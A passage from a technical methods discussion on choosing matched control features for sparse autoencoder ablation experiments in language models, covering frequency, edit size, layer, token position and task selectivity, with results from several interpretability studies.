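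Two sets of features can match on how often each feature fires but differ in how often the features fire together. Nine features that each fire on 10% of prompts might all fire on the same prompts, while their nine controls each fire on different prompts. Both sets have the same average number of active features, but ablating the first removes nine features at once on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest. The combined effect could be quite different, so a report of the experiment should also give, for each set, the share of prompts on which at least one feature fires.

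Re-weighting the controls is an alternative that avoids losing pairs. Suppose 30% of the candidates but only 10% of the controls fire at more than 1% of tokens. Giving each of those controls a weight of 3, and every other control a weight of 0.78, raises the controls' weighted share to 30%. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) similarly re-weighted features to compare dictionaries of different widths, and its main results held. However, a few heavily weighted controls can determine the result, and re-weighting can't help if no control fires as often as the candidates.

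### Matching on frequency and strength together

Controls matched on frequency can still fire more weakly than the candidate. In its first run, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave each of 600 candidates one control matched only on firing rate, and 46% of the candidates and 7% of the controls passed the ablation test. After a revision that also matched on mean activation, 45% of the candidates passed, as did 2% of the controls when each candidate again had only one. (The 0.5% in earlier sections comes from using three controls per candidate.) The revision also changed the ablation formula and how the study assigned concepts to features, so the drop in the share of controls that passed may not be due to matching on mean activation.

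Hoang and colleagues matched whole sets of features on both properties. They worked with three types of dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and four tasks that the model has to solve from information in the prompt:

- In sequence copying, a pattern of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, and the model has to give the label for the triggers in a new list.
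- In PrOntoQA, the model completes a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a".
- In translation, the prompt gives examples in a new language, and the model translates another word.

The candidates for each task were all the features that met the 90% rule described above. Hoang and colleagues ablated them together at the final token, using only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then ablated 20 control sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly their features fired.

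| Dictionary | Task | Features ablated | Accuracy without candidates | Accuracy without controls (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3 ± 0.4% |
| ReLU | Word Content | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4 ± 4.0% |
| ReLU | PrOntoQA | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4 ± 1.4% |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7 ± 0.5% |
| TopK | Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7 ± 1.1% |
| TopK | Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6 ± 4.0% |
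| TopK | PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7 ± 1.8% |
| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2 ± 0.6% |
| Matryoshka | Copying | 4 | 64.3% | 95.8 ± 2.1% |
| Matryoshka | Word Content | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7 ± 1.0% |
| Matryoshka | PrOntoQA | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1 ± 4.6% |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5 ± 2.4% |

Ablating the candidates lowered accuracy more than ablating the matched controls in all 12 cases. The most striking case was Word Content with the TopK dictionary, where removing nine candidates lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched controls left it at 93.6% on average. The smallest gap between the candidates' accuracy and the controls' mean was about four standard deviations.

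The paper's p-values are less useful than these differences because neither set compares the candidates with the controls. One set tests whether ablating the candidates lowered accuracy compared with the intact model. The other set comes from the control draws and appears, from its values, to test whether the controls fell below 100%.

This null rules out the number of features as an explanation, since an arbitrary set of nine features would not have done this much damage. It also makes ordinary differences in activity an unlikely explanation, but how unlikely depends on the quality of the match. Hoang and colleagues do not report a tolerance, a balance check or a corpus for the matching. Close matches on the task must have been scarce, because the candidate sets already included every feature that met the 90% rule. Some of the controls were active, since accuracy would otherwise have stayed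 at 100%. But a control set that was active on only half the prompts could not have lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Reporting how often each control set was active at the final token would show whether inactivity limited the damage it could do.

Features are also matched one by one, but the ablation removes the sum of their contributions. Nine contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length 9 if they all point the same way, but only of length 3 if they are perpendicular to each other. The candidates' combined edit could therefore be larger than the controls', even if every feature had a perfect match.

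The null also doesn't show that the candidates are specific to their task. With the TopK dictionary, the sets for copying and Word Content had an overlap of 0.40 (shared features divided by all features in either set), which means that 4 of the 5 copying features were also among the 9 Word Content features. Hoang and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of features that serve many tasks of this kind. The same features might also help the model predict ordinary text, and controls matched on frequency and strength can't rule that out.

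## Matching on the size and place of the edit

A control that fires as often as the candidate can still be a poor match if ablating it removes a much shorter vector. The added loss is roughly proportional to the length of the vector removed, whatever that vector represents, so ablating a candidate can raise the loss more than ablating any of its frequency-matched controls just because the candidate's edit is larger. The location of the edit can have the same effect, since an edit of a given size raises the loss more at some layers and tokens than at others.

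### Three meanings of magnitude

Researchers use "magnitude" for three quantities, and only one of them is the size of the edit.

The decoder norm is the length of the feature's decoder vector d. Ablation removes a·d, where a is the feature's activation, so doubling d and halving every activation leaves the edit unchanged. Many dictionaries fix every decoder vector at length 1, as Guo and colleagues assume in their proofs. Matching on decoder norm achieves nothing in those dictionaries.

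The mean activation when active is the average of a over the tokens where the feature fires. If the decoder vectors have length 1, it equals the average size of the edit, but it doesn't show how much that size varies between tokens. Suppose two features each fire at 10 tokens with a mean activation of 10. One has an activation of 10 at every token, and the other has 5 at nine tokens and 55 at the tenth. The squared activations add up to 1,000 for the first and 3,250 for the second. If the KL divergence grows with the square of the edit and the two features are equally sensitive, ablating the second causes more than three times as much total divergence.

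At each token the experiment edits, the ablation removes a vector whose norm is a times the norm of d. This norm is the quantity to match because it measures how much the ablation changes the residual stream.

For a set of features, the vector removed is the sum of their contributions, and its length depends on the angles between them. If two contributions u and v meet at an angle θ, then

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

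With lengths of 3 and 4, the sum of the norms is always 7, but the norm of the sum varies:

| Angle between the contributions | Norm of the vector removed |
|---|---|
| 0° | 7.0 |
| 60° | 6.1 |
| 90° | 5.0 |
| 120° | 3.6 |

A researcher who matched sets on their total activation would treat these four edits as equal, although the largest is almost twice as long as the smallest. The safe procedure is to add the vectors first and then measure the length of their sum.

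### A comparison that changed sign

Noël provides a striking example of what happens when edit size is left out. As mentioned earlier, ablating a feature from the most common tenth of a trained dictionary typically removed about four times as much as ablating one from the rarest tenth. Noël then asked whether the rarest tenth mattered more or less than features from an untrained dictionary that fired equally rarely. The answer depended on whether the analysis divided each feature's KL divergence by the norm of the vector removed:

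| Measure | Ratio, trained to untrained | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
| KL divergence per unit of edit | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

Both rows use the same features and ablations. The rare trained features had about two-thirds the effect of the untrained ones by the first measure and about 1.7 times the effect by the second. Neither interval includes 1, the value that would mean no difference, so a paper that reported either row alone would appear to have a clear finding.

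As in Noël's other comparisons, each ratio is a median over all pairs of features, one from each group (the Hodges–Lehmann estimate). Here, groups of 40 and 35 features give 1,400 pairs. A median is a sensible choice because a single feature with a very large ablation effect could dominate an average. In nine public dictionaries, the largest effect among 300 sampled features was between 33 and 464 times the median effect.

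The intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the features many times with replacement, recomputes the estimate each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. The p-values come from the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's features tend to rank above the other's. Noël first paired this test with an interval for the ratio of the two groups' medians, which the test doesn't measure, and the two results seemed to contradict each other. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate avoids this because it belongs to the same framework as the test.

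Noël concludes that the apparent effect of frequency was an effect of size. After the division, frequency no longer predicted a feature's effect in either dictionary. Dividing one ratio by the other (0.683 by 1.687) gives 0.40, so ablating a rare trained feature probably removed a vector about 40% as long as ablating its untrained counterpart did, even though the two were matched on frequency.

Both rows can be correct because they measure different things. The raw figure shows how much deleting a rare feature changes the output, while the figure per unit is more relevant to the claim that training found directions to which the model is especially sensitive. However, the groups were small and one end of the first interval is close to 1, so the example is better evidence that edit size can reverse a conclusion than it is for either ratio.

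### Dividing by size or matching on it

Dividing each effect by the size of its edit takes little compute and keeps every control, but it assumes that effects are proportional to edit size. If they aren't, the results still depend partly on edit size.

With KL divergence, the assumption fails for small edits, where the divergence grows with the square of the edit's norm. Dividing by the norm once then leaves a result that is still proportional to the norm. In Noël's comparison, this would have understated the rare features' advantage. If the squared relationship held exactly and their edits were 40% as long, dividing by 0.40² would be correct and would give a ratio of about 4 instead of 1.687.

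For larger edits, the evidence on proportionality is mixed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) varied the strength of one internal signal from its normal value to its opposite and measured how other directions in the model responded. A straight line predicted the responses with a median error of 9% of their range. Beyond full inversion, the responses levelled off. Ablation only takes a feature from its normal value to zero, which favours the linear approximation, but the paper measured responses inside the model, not KL divergences.

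Other experiments have found a flat region around the unedited residual stream. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated vectors at an early layer of six models towards various directions, keeping their length constant, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect and larger ones much more. In GPT-2, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that KL divergence stayed nearly flat for short pushes and rose roughly linearly for longer ones. The choice of measure may explain part of this pattern. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cautions that KL divergence can make the flat region look flatter and the later rise steeper.

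Suppose the KL divergence is zero for edits up to length 5 and then rises by 0.01 per unit of length. Ablating a candidate feature removes a vector of length 15 and gives a divergence of 0.10, or 0.0067 per unit. Ablating a control feature removes a vector of length 6 and gives 0.01, or 0.0017 per unit. The candidate appears to have four times the effect per unit, although both features follow the same curve.

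Matching avoids this problem because it needs no assumption about the curve's shape. If the control's edit were also 15 units long, its divergence would be 0.10 as well. As with frequency matching, though, this leaves fewer controls to choose from.

The researcher can also combine the remedies by choosing controls within, say, 20% of the candidate's edit size and then dividing to correct for the remaining difference in size. The assumption about the curve then has to hold only over that narrow range. Plotting log effect against log edit size for all available controls helps show what to divide by. A slope near 1 supports dividing by the norm, and a slope near 2 supports dividing by its square.

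Another option is to rescale each control's edit to the size of the candidate's. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of size measure matters. They replaced the activations of a few features in one sentence with those from a similar sentence that called for a different next word, such as "are" instead of "is". They computed the activations once with the dictionary's own encoder and once with an optimisation procedure, and rescaled the second version of the edit to match the strength of the first. They then measured the remaining difference in logits between the two versions' effects.

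On 304 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, equalising the total norm left an average gap of 0.181, while equalising the KL divergence left 0.021. The encoder's version changed the model's preferred answer on 175 of the prompts, and the version with equal total norm failed to change it on 11 of those. But on 24 prompts where the answer was "himself" or "herself", equalising the norm separately at each token left the smallest gap, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL divergence and 0.085 for total norm. On those prompts, the two versions of the edit pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their norm differently across the tokens.

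Matching on total norm did worst of the three in both cases, so matching at each token is preferable where the features' activations allow it. Equalising the KL divergence is an option only if the readout is something else, because otherwise it would remove the effect the experiment is supposed to measure.

Rescaling a control's edit upward subtracts more than the feature contributed, which moves the residual stream to a state that ablating the feature would never produce. Rescaling can also fail to equalise the KL divergence. In a harder version of the gender test, with edits deliberately turned away from the encoder's direction, Zhang and colleagues could equalise it on only 16 of 40 prompts when they allowed a stretch factor of up to 2. Raising the limit to 4 made many of the failed matches succeed across their experiments, and these cases generally had larger gaps than the ones that had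 matched at first. A summary of successful matches can therefore leave out the cases where the comparison looks worst, so the failures should be reported too.

Edits of the same size can also disrupt the model by different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions changed the KL divergence up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones.

### Building a control set of equal size

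In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simple algorithm to match the norm for sets of features. They studied whether the reasoning a model writes before answering draws on the same features as a direct answer. They ran each question both ways and took as candidates the features active at the answer token in both runs. They then ablated these candidates from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

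To build a control set, the algorithm takes the features that were active only in the direct run and proceeds as follows:

1. Add up the candidates' contributions and compute the norm of the result. This is the target.
2. Put the other features in random order.
3. Add them to the control set one at a time, recomputing the norm of the combined vector after each addition.
4. Stop when that norm is within a chosen tolerance of the target.

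Suppose the target norm is 10 and the tolerance is 5%, so any norm from 9.5 to 10.5 is acceptable. If the features' contributions are perpendicular and have lengths of 6, 5, 4 and 5, the combined norm grows from 6 to 7.8, 8.8 and 10.1, and the algorithm stops after the fourth feature. If the fourth contribution had a length of 7 instead, the norm would jump from 8.8 to 11.2 and exceed the upper limit. An implementation therefore needs a rule for overshooting, such as skipping that feature and trying the next.

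The table shows results for three of the five models on two of the four datasets: ARC-Easy (multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The figures are averages across layers.

| Model | Dataset | Candidate features | Other active features | Probability lost, candidates | Probability lost, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 13.5 | 5.2 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
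| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 10.2 | 8.4 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ARC-Easy | 52.8 | 32.5 | 0.810 | 0.069 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 24.9 | 47.2 | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Easy | 51.1 | 48.9 | 0.924 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.169 | 0.066 |

The candidates had a larger effect than the norm-matched controls for every model and dataset, including those not shown. Wang and colleagues describe the controls' effects as close to zero, which is roughly true for the Gemma models. In Llama, however, the controls had 45% to 62% of the candidates' effect, so the size of the edit could explain a substantial part of the result there.

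Even these comparisons may make the candidates look better than they are, because the pool of control features was often too small. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the pool had fewer features than the candidate set. For Llama on ARC-Easy, about 5 control features had to produce an edit as long as the one from 13 or 14 candidates. If the features' contributions were perpendicular, each control's contribution would have to be about 1.6 times as long as a typical candidate's.

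The controls were probably weaker than the candidates. Ablating the same number of the most strongly active features had only slightly more effect than ablating the candidates, which suggests the candidates were mostly among the strongest. When the algorithm runs out of features before it reaches the target norm, the control edit is smaller than the candidate edit, and calling it norm-matched would be misleading. Llama's results fit this explanation. Random sets matched only on the number of features had about the same effect as the norm-matched sets, as expected if both used nearly the whole pool.

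The results on GSM8K are more reassuring for the other four models, because their pools were larger than their candidate sets. In these models, the candidates' effect was 2.6 to 7.3 times that of the controls. A report of such an experiment should give the tolerance, the share of control sets that fell within it and their average norm. If too few sets reach the target, the researcher can ablate a smaller candidate set or draw controls from features that are active on similar prompts.

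Two sets with equal norms can also contain different numbers of features, which may matter a little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that an edit split between two concept directions had less effect than an equally long edit along one of them. Their fitted curve implies that an edit split evenly between two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% longer than an edit along one to have the same effect. If the pattern extends to larger sets, an edit spread evenly over 16 directions would have to be about 20% longer.

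### The same layer

The candidates and controls in that experiment were at the same layer and token, so the place of the edit can't explain the difference between them. Edits of equal length are not comparable if they are made at different layers or tokens.

The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a vector of norm 10 is a larger share of it at an early layer than at a late one. Expressing each edit as a share of that norm doesn't make edits at different layers comparable. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise at different layers of LLaMA-2-7B, each time with a norm equal to 1% of the layer's output, and tracked its effect through the rest of the network. Noise added at an early layer grew relative to the residual stream, while noise added at middle and late layers shrank. When they reduced the noise to 0.01%, it grew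 wherever they added it.

Jing and colleagues also found that middle layers only a few positions apart could differ substantially in how well the network absorbed the noise, so a correction based on depth alone would be unreliable. The straightforward solution is to draw controls from the candidate's own dictionary, since each dictionary describes a single layer. If the candidates span several layers, each control should come from the same layer as the feature it replaces, and the norms should match within each layer.

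In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report a case in which an apparent advantage for sparse features remained when the edits were matched on total norm, but reversed when they were matched on layer or on the span of the decoder vectors.

The layer of an edit also affects how much of the damage reaches later tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Noël found that the KL divergence three tokens after the edited token was 38% of the divergence at the edited token for edits at layer 5, 36% at layer 12, 8% at layer 19 and 2% at layer 24. Measuring only at the edited token therefore misses more of the effect of an edit at an early layer than at a late one.

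### Comparable tokens

A feature fires at many tokens, and researchers commonly measure its effect at the one where it fires most strongly. Noël tested this choice by training six dictionaries from the same random starting weights. Each differed from the standard version in at most one respect, such as the learning rate or the order of the training text, so a feature with a given number meant roughly the same thing in all six. Yet on Gemma-2-2B, two dictionaries had the same top token for only 13.9% of features on average. Picking at random among the tokens where each feature fired would have given 3.5% agreement.

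Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences of text to 10.0% with 1,536, because the dictionaries had more tokens to choose from. Google's public dictionaries agreed more often, but even when two of them had nearly identical decoder vectors for a feature, they chose the same token only about 60% of the time.

The choice matters because a feature's effect depends on where it fires. In one design, with 200 features measured at six tokens in each dictionary, differences between tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variance in effects, and differences between features accounted for 16.9%. Noël no longer uses this design to compare dictionaries because the tokens were chosen separately for each one, which mixed disagreement due to the tokens with disagreement due to the dictionaries. In a later design, disagreement between dictionaries about particular features fell from 7.6% of the variance to about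 zero once Noël measured all six dictionaries at the same tokens. In a second model, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

The same problem affects a comparison between a candidate and its controls. If they fire at different tokens, the candidate can have a larger effect because predictions at its tokens are easier to disturb. Matching on the obvious properties of tokens won't rule this out. Noël found that a token's position in the sequence, the strength of the activation there and its rank among the feature's activations together explained only 0.5% of the variation.

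The most direct remedy is to measure both features at tokens where both fire and compare their effects token by token. Cho and colleagues likewise measure each control at the candidate's own positions. This works well on tasks where all prompts have the same structure, because the researcher can edit the answer token in each one.

If the features rarely fire together, the researcher can average each one's effect over many of its firing tokens, drawn at random from the same documents. With the proportions in Noël's first design, the feature would account for only about 20% of the variance in single-token measurements, ignoring differences between dictionaries. Averaging over 20 independently chosen tokens would raise that to about 83%. However, averaging reduces only the noise from sampling tokens. If the candidate always fires at tokens where predictions are fragile, its average will still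 be high.

The candidate and the controls need the same rule for choosing tokens. If a researcher ablates the candidate at its strongest token, where its activation is 40, and the controls at random tokens, where their activations average 10, the edits differ fourfold in size even if the features have the same mean activation. The edit sizes used for matching should therefore come from the tokens the experiment edits.

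The first position in each sequence needs separate treatment. Many models place a special marker there, and its vector can be far longer than any other. Noël found that a dictionary's approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the true vector at this position, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including this position lowered the share of variance explained by one of Google's dictionaries from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means that the approximation is worse than always guessing the average vector.

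One such position can ruin a size match. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1,000 at the first token of a prompt and 10 at five later tokens. The first token contributes 1,000,000 to the squared edit size and the other five together contribute 500, so matching on total norm would in effect match only the first token. Guo and colleagues leave the first position unedited when they ablate a feature. The statistics used to choose the controls should also exclude it.

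## Testing task selectivity against general importance

Ablating a candidate feature can harm task performance far more than ablating controls matched on firing frequency, edit size, layer and token, even if the candidate has no special connection to the task. The model may rely on that feature for nearly all text. The matches so far don't rule this out because they don't equalise general importance, which is the harm that ablating a feature does on ordinary text.

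The matched-set experiment by Hoang and colleagues does not rule out that the features are generally important. They call the features' contribution specific, but they measured the effect of ablating each set only on the task for which they had selected it. Their published numbers would be the same if removing those features also ruined factual recall.

General importance can vary a lot even among parts of a model that look comparable. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating the attention heads chosen for one task in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, but results across the ten sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. The chosen heads came mostly from the first layer, where some heads probably matter for almost every input.

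### Matching on harm to ordinary text

One remedy is to choose controls that harm ordinary text as much as the candidate does:

1. Collect ordinary text that doesn't contain the task, since otherwise the match could remove the effect under study.
2. Ablate the candidate throughout this text and record the average increase in loss.
3. Do the same for the other features, using gradient estimates to make a shortlist if there are too many to ablate.
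4. Keep the features whose increase is within, say, 20% of the candidate's.
5. Ablate the candidate and these controls on the task.

Suppose ablating the candidate adds 0.004 to the loss per token on ordinary text, and ablating each control adds between 0.0032 and 0.0048. If ablating the candidate adds 0.30 to the loss on the task and ablating the controls adds 0.06 on average, general importance accounts for about a fifth of the candidate's effect. If the controls' average is 0.28 instead, general importance accounts for nearly all of the effect.

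*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed parameters from language models and tested how well the damaged models still predicted recordings of brain activity. Removing a core set of parameters made these predictions worse, but it also severely damaged the models' ability to predict text, so the loss could have come from general breakdown. The paper describes its random-ablation control as insufficient and proposes controls that remove different parameters but damage language modelling by the same amount.

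Ablations that remove the same number of parts can cause different amounts of general damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed the six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, with wide variation between draws. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same, at 21.0% without the attention layers and 20.6% without the random ones, probably because both damaged models were close to guessing. Matching ablations on general damage therefore requires loss or another continuous measure.

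Noise can also make the controls a poor match for the candidate. Suppose ablating most features adds about 0.001 to the loss, and the researcher chooses controls that seem to add 0.004. If the estimates come from a small sample, many of those controls will be ordinary features whose effects were overestimated. Ablating them will tend to harm the task less than ablating features that really add 0.004, so the candidate will look more selective than it is. The researcher can check the match by measuring the chosen controls again on fresh text.

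Matching also works poorly for candidates that rarely fire on ordinary text. Ablating a feature for a rare language may barely raise the average loss on English, and the same would be true of most features in the dictionary, including those that never fire on the task. The controls must therefore also be active on the task, as in earlier sections.

### Comparing the task with another task

The other remedy is to measure the harm on a comparison task and subtract it. This calculation is called a difference-in-differences:

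(candidate − control on the task) − (candidate − control on the comparison task)

In this invented example, the task is arithmetic, the comparison task is translation, and the numbers are increases in loss:

| | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average control | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Candidate minus control | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ablating the candidate feature harms arithmetic three times as much as ablating the average control (0.30 compared with 0.10). If no control harms arithmetic by more than 0.15, the candidate has a larger effect than every control. But ablating the candidate also harms translation by 0.20 more than ablating the average control, the same excess as for arithmetic. The difference-in-differences is therefore zero, so there is no evidence that the feature is selective for arithmetic.

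Both columns need controls because, without them, the candidate could look weakly selective for harming arithmetic by 0.05 more than translation. The average control shows the same difference, since arithmetic is slightly easier to disrupt. If the candidate had added only 0.07 to the loss on translation, the difference-in-differences would have been 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, and most of its excess effect over the control on arithmetic would have been selective.

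The two remedies are closely related. If the controls match the candidate on the comparison task, the second bracket is zero, and only the difference on the task remains. Subtraction lets the researcher keep every control, but it assumes that general harm adds the same amount to both tasks. (Amnesic probing's Selectivity control, despite its name, tests whether losing one property explains the damage, not whether the damage is confined to one task.)

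The comparison task determines what kind of selectivity the experiment can show. Ablating a feature that responds to digits may harm arithmetic much more than translation, but harm the reading of dates just as much. The feature would then be selective for numbers rather than arithmetic in particular. With Hoang and colleagues' overlapping feature sets, ablating the copying features on translation would test whether they matter specifically for copying, while ablating them on factual recall would test whether they matter specifically for tasks that the model solves from the prompt.

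*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* shows how much the calculation can change a conclusion. In GPT-2, ablating the five selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer on copying by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But it also lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by an average of about 0.273, so the effect on copying was only 0.139 larger than the effect on arithmetic. Across random groups of five heads, the same difference averaged 0.011, and its middle 90% ran from −0.130 to 0.163 (p = 0.078). In a larger run, planned in advance, the selected heads' difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads clearly mattered for copying, but much of their effect was probably general. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 for the selected heads and 0.023 for the controls (p = 0.001), so the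 test can also give a positive result.

### Ceilings, floors and unequal difficulty

The subtraction is misleading when equal damage produces unequal changes in the readout. Suppose ablating the candidate reduces the correct answer's lead over the next most likely answer by 1 logit on every question of two tasks. On the harder task, the lead was between 0 and 1 logit on 30% of questions before ablation, so accuracy falls 30 points. On the easier task, where the intact model is close to 100% accurate, the lead was that small on only 2% of questions, so accuracy falls 2 points. If the controls lower accuracy by 3 points on the harder task and none on the easier one, the difference-in-differences is (30 − 3) − (2 − 0) = 25 points. The candidate looks highly selective, although ablating it reduced the lead equally on both tasks.

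Starting both tasks at the same accuracy doesn't solve this. Hoang and colleagues' tasks all started at 100%, but the model could still have been much more confident on some than on others. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would solve it here, because the candidate would change the lead by 1 logit on both tasks.

At the other extreme, accuracy can't fall if it is already zero. In the attention-head study, GPT-2 correctly answered 99.5% of the copying questions and none of the arithmetic questions. If the study had measured accuracy, any harm to copying would have looked perfectly selective. It used log-probability instead, which can fall even when the answer is wrong.

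A continuous readout still leaves the problem of unequal difficulty. The intact model's average log-probability was −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic. The candidates' average effects correspond to a fall in the probability of a typical copying answer from about 44% to 29%, and of a typical arithmetic answer from about 0.059% to 0.045%. The ablations therefore harmed arithmetic about two-thirds as much as copying on the log scale, but hardly at all on the probability scale. Both scales are valid, so a better design would use a comparison task that the model performs about as well as the main one. If no such task is available, the researcher can report the result on both scales and treat a finding that appears on only one as weak.

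### Ratios with tiny denominators

Some researchers divide the effect on the task by the effect on ordinary text instead of subtracting. This selectivity ratio has no units, which seems convenient, but it is unreliable when the effect on ordinary text is close to zero.

The ratio of task importance to general importance becomes unstable when general importance is near zero, as in Elimadi (2026), *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. The study compared an ordinary GPT-2 with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, and used gradients to estimate how much each dictionary feature contributed to a task and to predicting ordinary text. The task estimates were around 10⁻² and the ordinary-text estimates around 10⁻⁸, so the ratio would be about a million. If the ordinary-text estimate rose from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, the ratio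 would halve, although both values are practically zero. Subtracting the ordinary-text estimate from the task estimate would give nearly the same result in both cases. Elimadi concluded that the ratio was uninformative for both models.

A feature that matters on ordinary text can still have an estimated average effect near zero there, because it rarely fires or because it helps about as often as it hurts. A researcher who finds such a small denominator should check how often the feature fires on that text and average its absolute effects as well as its signed effects.

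Elimadi instead ablated the 100 features with the largest task estimates and measured the KL divergence on the task's own prompts. This measures each feature's effect on the whole output distribution, but not how much the feature matters on other text. An early version edited only the final token, where 98 of the 100 features for one task never fired because they acted at the names earlier in the prompt. After Elimadi moved the edits to those positions, all 100 were active. Ablating features of the more robust model tended to cause less divergence on average, but one of the three training runs gave the opposite result on that task, so Elimadi treats the pattern as tentative.

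### A three-part test for grammatical errors

A selectivity test can also require that the candidate have almost no effect outside the task. Hardy and Padó (2026) used this approach in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* to look for features that detect grammatical errors. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The pairs covered 13 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the candidates were the features with the highest activation on the ungrammatical sentences relative to the grammatical ones. If these features make the model treat errors as unlikely, ablating them should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences.

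To count as confirmed, a phenomenon had to meet three criteria at the same layer:

- Ablating the candidates makes the ungrammatical sentences more likely, and does so more than ablating the same number of random features.
- The log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average and does not differ significantly from its value under the random ablation.
- The ungrammatical sentences gain more than the grammatical ones, by a larger margin than under the random ablation.

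Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 of the phenomena met the first criterion in at least one layer. Only one phenomenon in GPT-2, and none in the five Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models, met all three criteria with statistical significance. Even the GPT-2 result is fragile, because no phenomenon meets all three in the paper's detailed results for that model, which use a different rule for choosing the layer. Hardy and Padó conclude that the candidates often carry information about how fluent a sentence is in general.

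The detailed results include an example of a large effect with little selectivity. The table shows changes in log-probability for four phenomena in GPT-2 and the difference-in-differences calculated from them. Each cell lists the candidates' effect first, then the controls'.

| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences | Difference-in-differences | Met third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
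| Subject–verb agreement | 0.26 / −0.02 | 0.23 / −0.02 | 0.03 | No |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.13 | No |
| Quantifiers | 0.44 / −0.05 | 0.13 / −0.05 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Filler–gap dependency | 0.59 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.38 | Yes |

For subject–verb agreement, ablating the candidate features made ungrammatical sentences more likely, and the effect was much larger than that of ablating the controls. But it made grammatical sentences more likely by nearly as much, so almost 90% of the advantage over the controls was not specific to errors. Ablating the controls had very little effect. Hardy and Padó drew the controls from features that responded at least slightly differently to the two kinds of sentence, but did not match them to the candidates on frequency or edit size.

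Determiner–noun agreement (as in "these books") failed the third criterion despite a clear difference-in-differences, because Hardy and Padó's formula also requires the ablated model to assign the ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than the grammatical ones. GPT-2 started with a preference of about 0.66 for the grammatical versions, and the ablation narrowed it to 0.52 without reversing it. Meeting this requirement therefore depends partly on how strongly the intact model prefers the correct sentence. Hardy and Padó marked the third criterion as met for restrictions on moving question words, although the difference-in-differences was slightly negative, at −0.05. A criterion based only on how much ablation changes the model's preferences would be a cleaner test of selectivity.

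The second criterion is stricter than selectivity requires, since a feature can matter much more for errors than for correct sentences and still have some effect on the latter. The result also depends on sample size. With enough sentences, even a trivial difference from the controls becomes significant and the candidates fail, while a small sample may miss a substantial difference and let them pass. A better test would set the largest acceptable effect in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit.

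### Features for single tokens

The single-token features that Cho and colleagues studied seem like an easy case for selectivity, because each one is tied to a particular vocabulary item. Their experiment is unusually large, covering all 208 layers for which a dictionary was available across seven combinations of model and dictionary. At each layer, they took features whose decoder direction pointed distinctly towards one token's embedding and measured the change in that token's logit over 4,096 passages of web text. They used the controls described earlier, with a mean activation within a factor of two of the candidate's.

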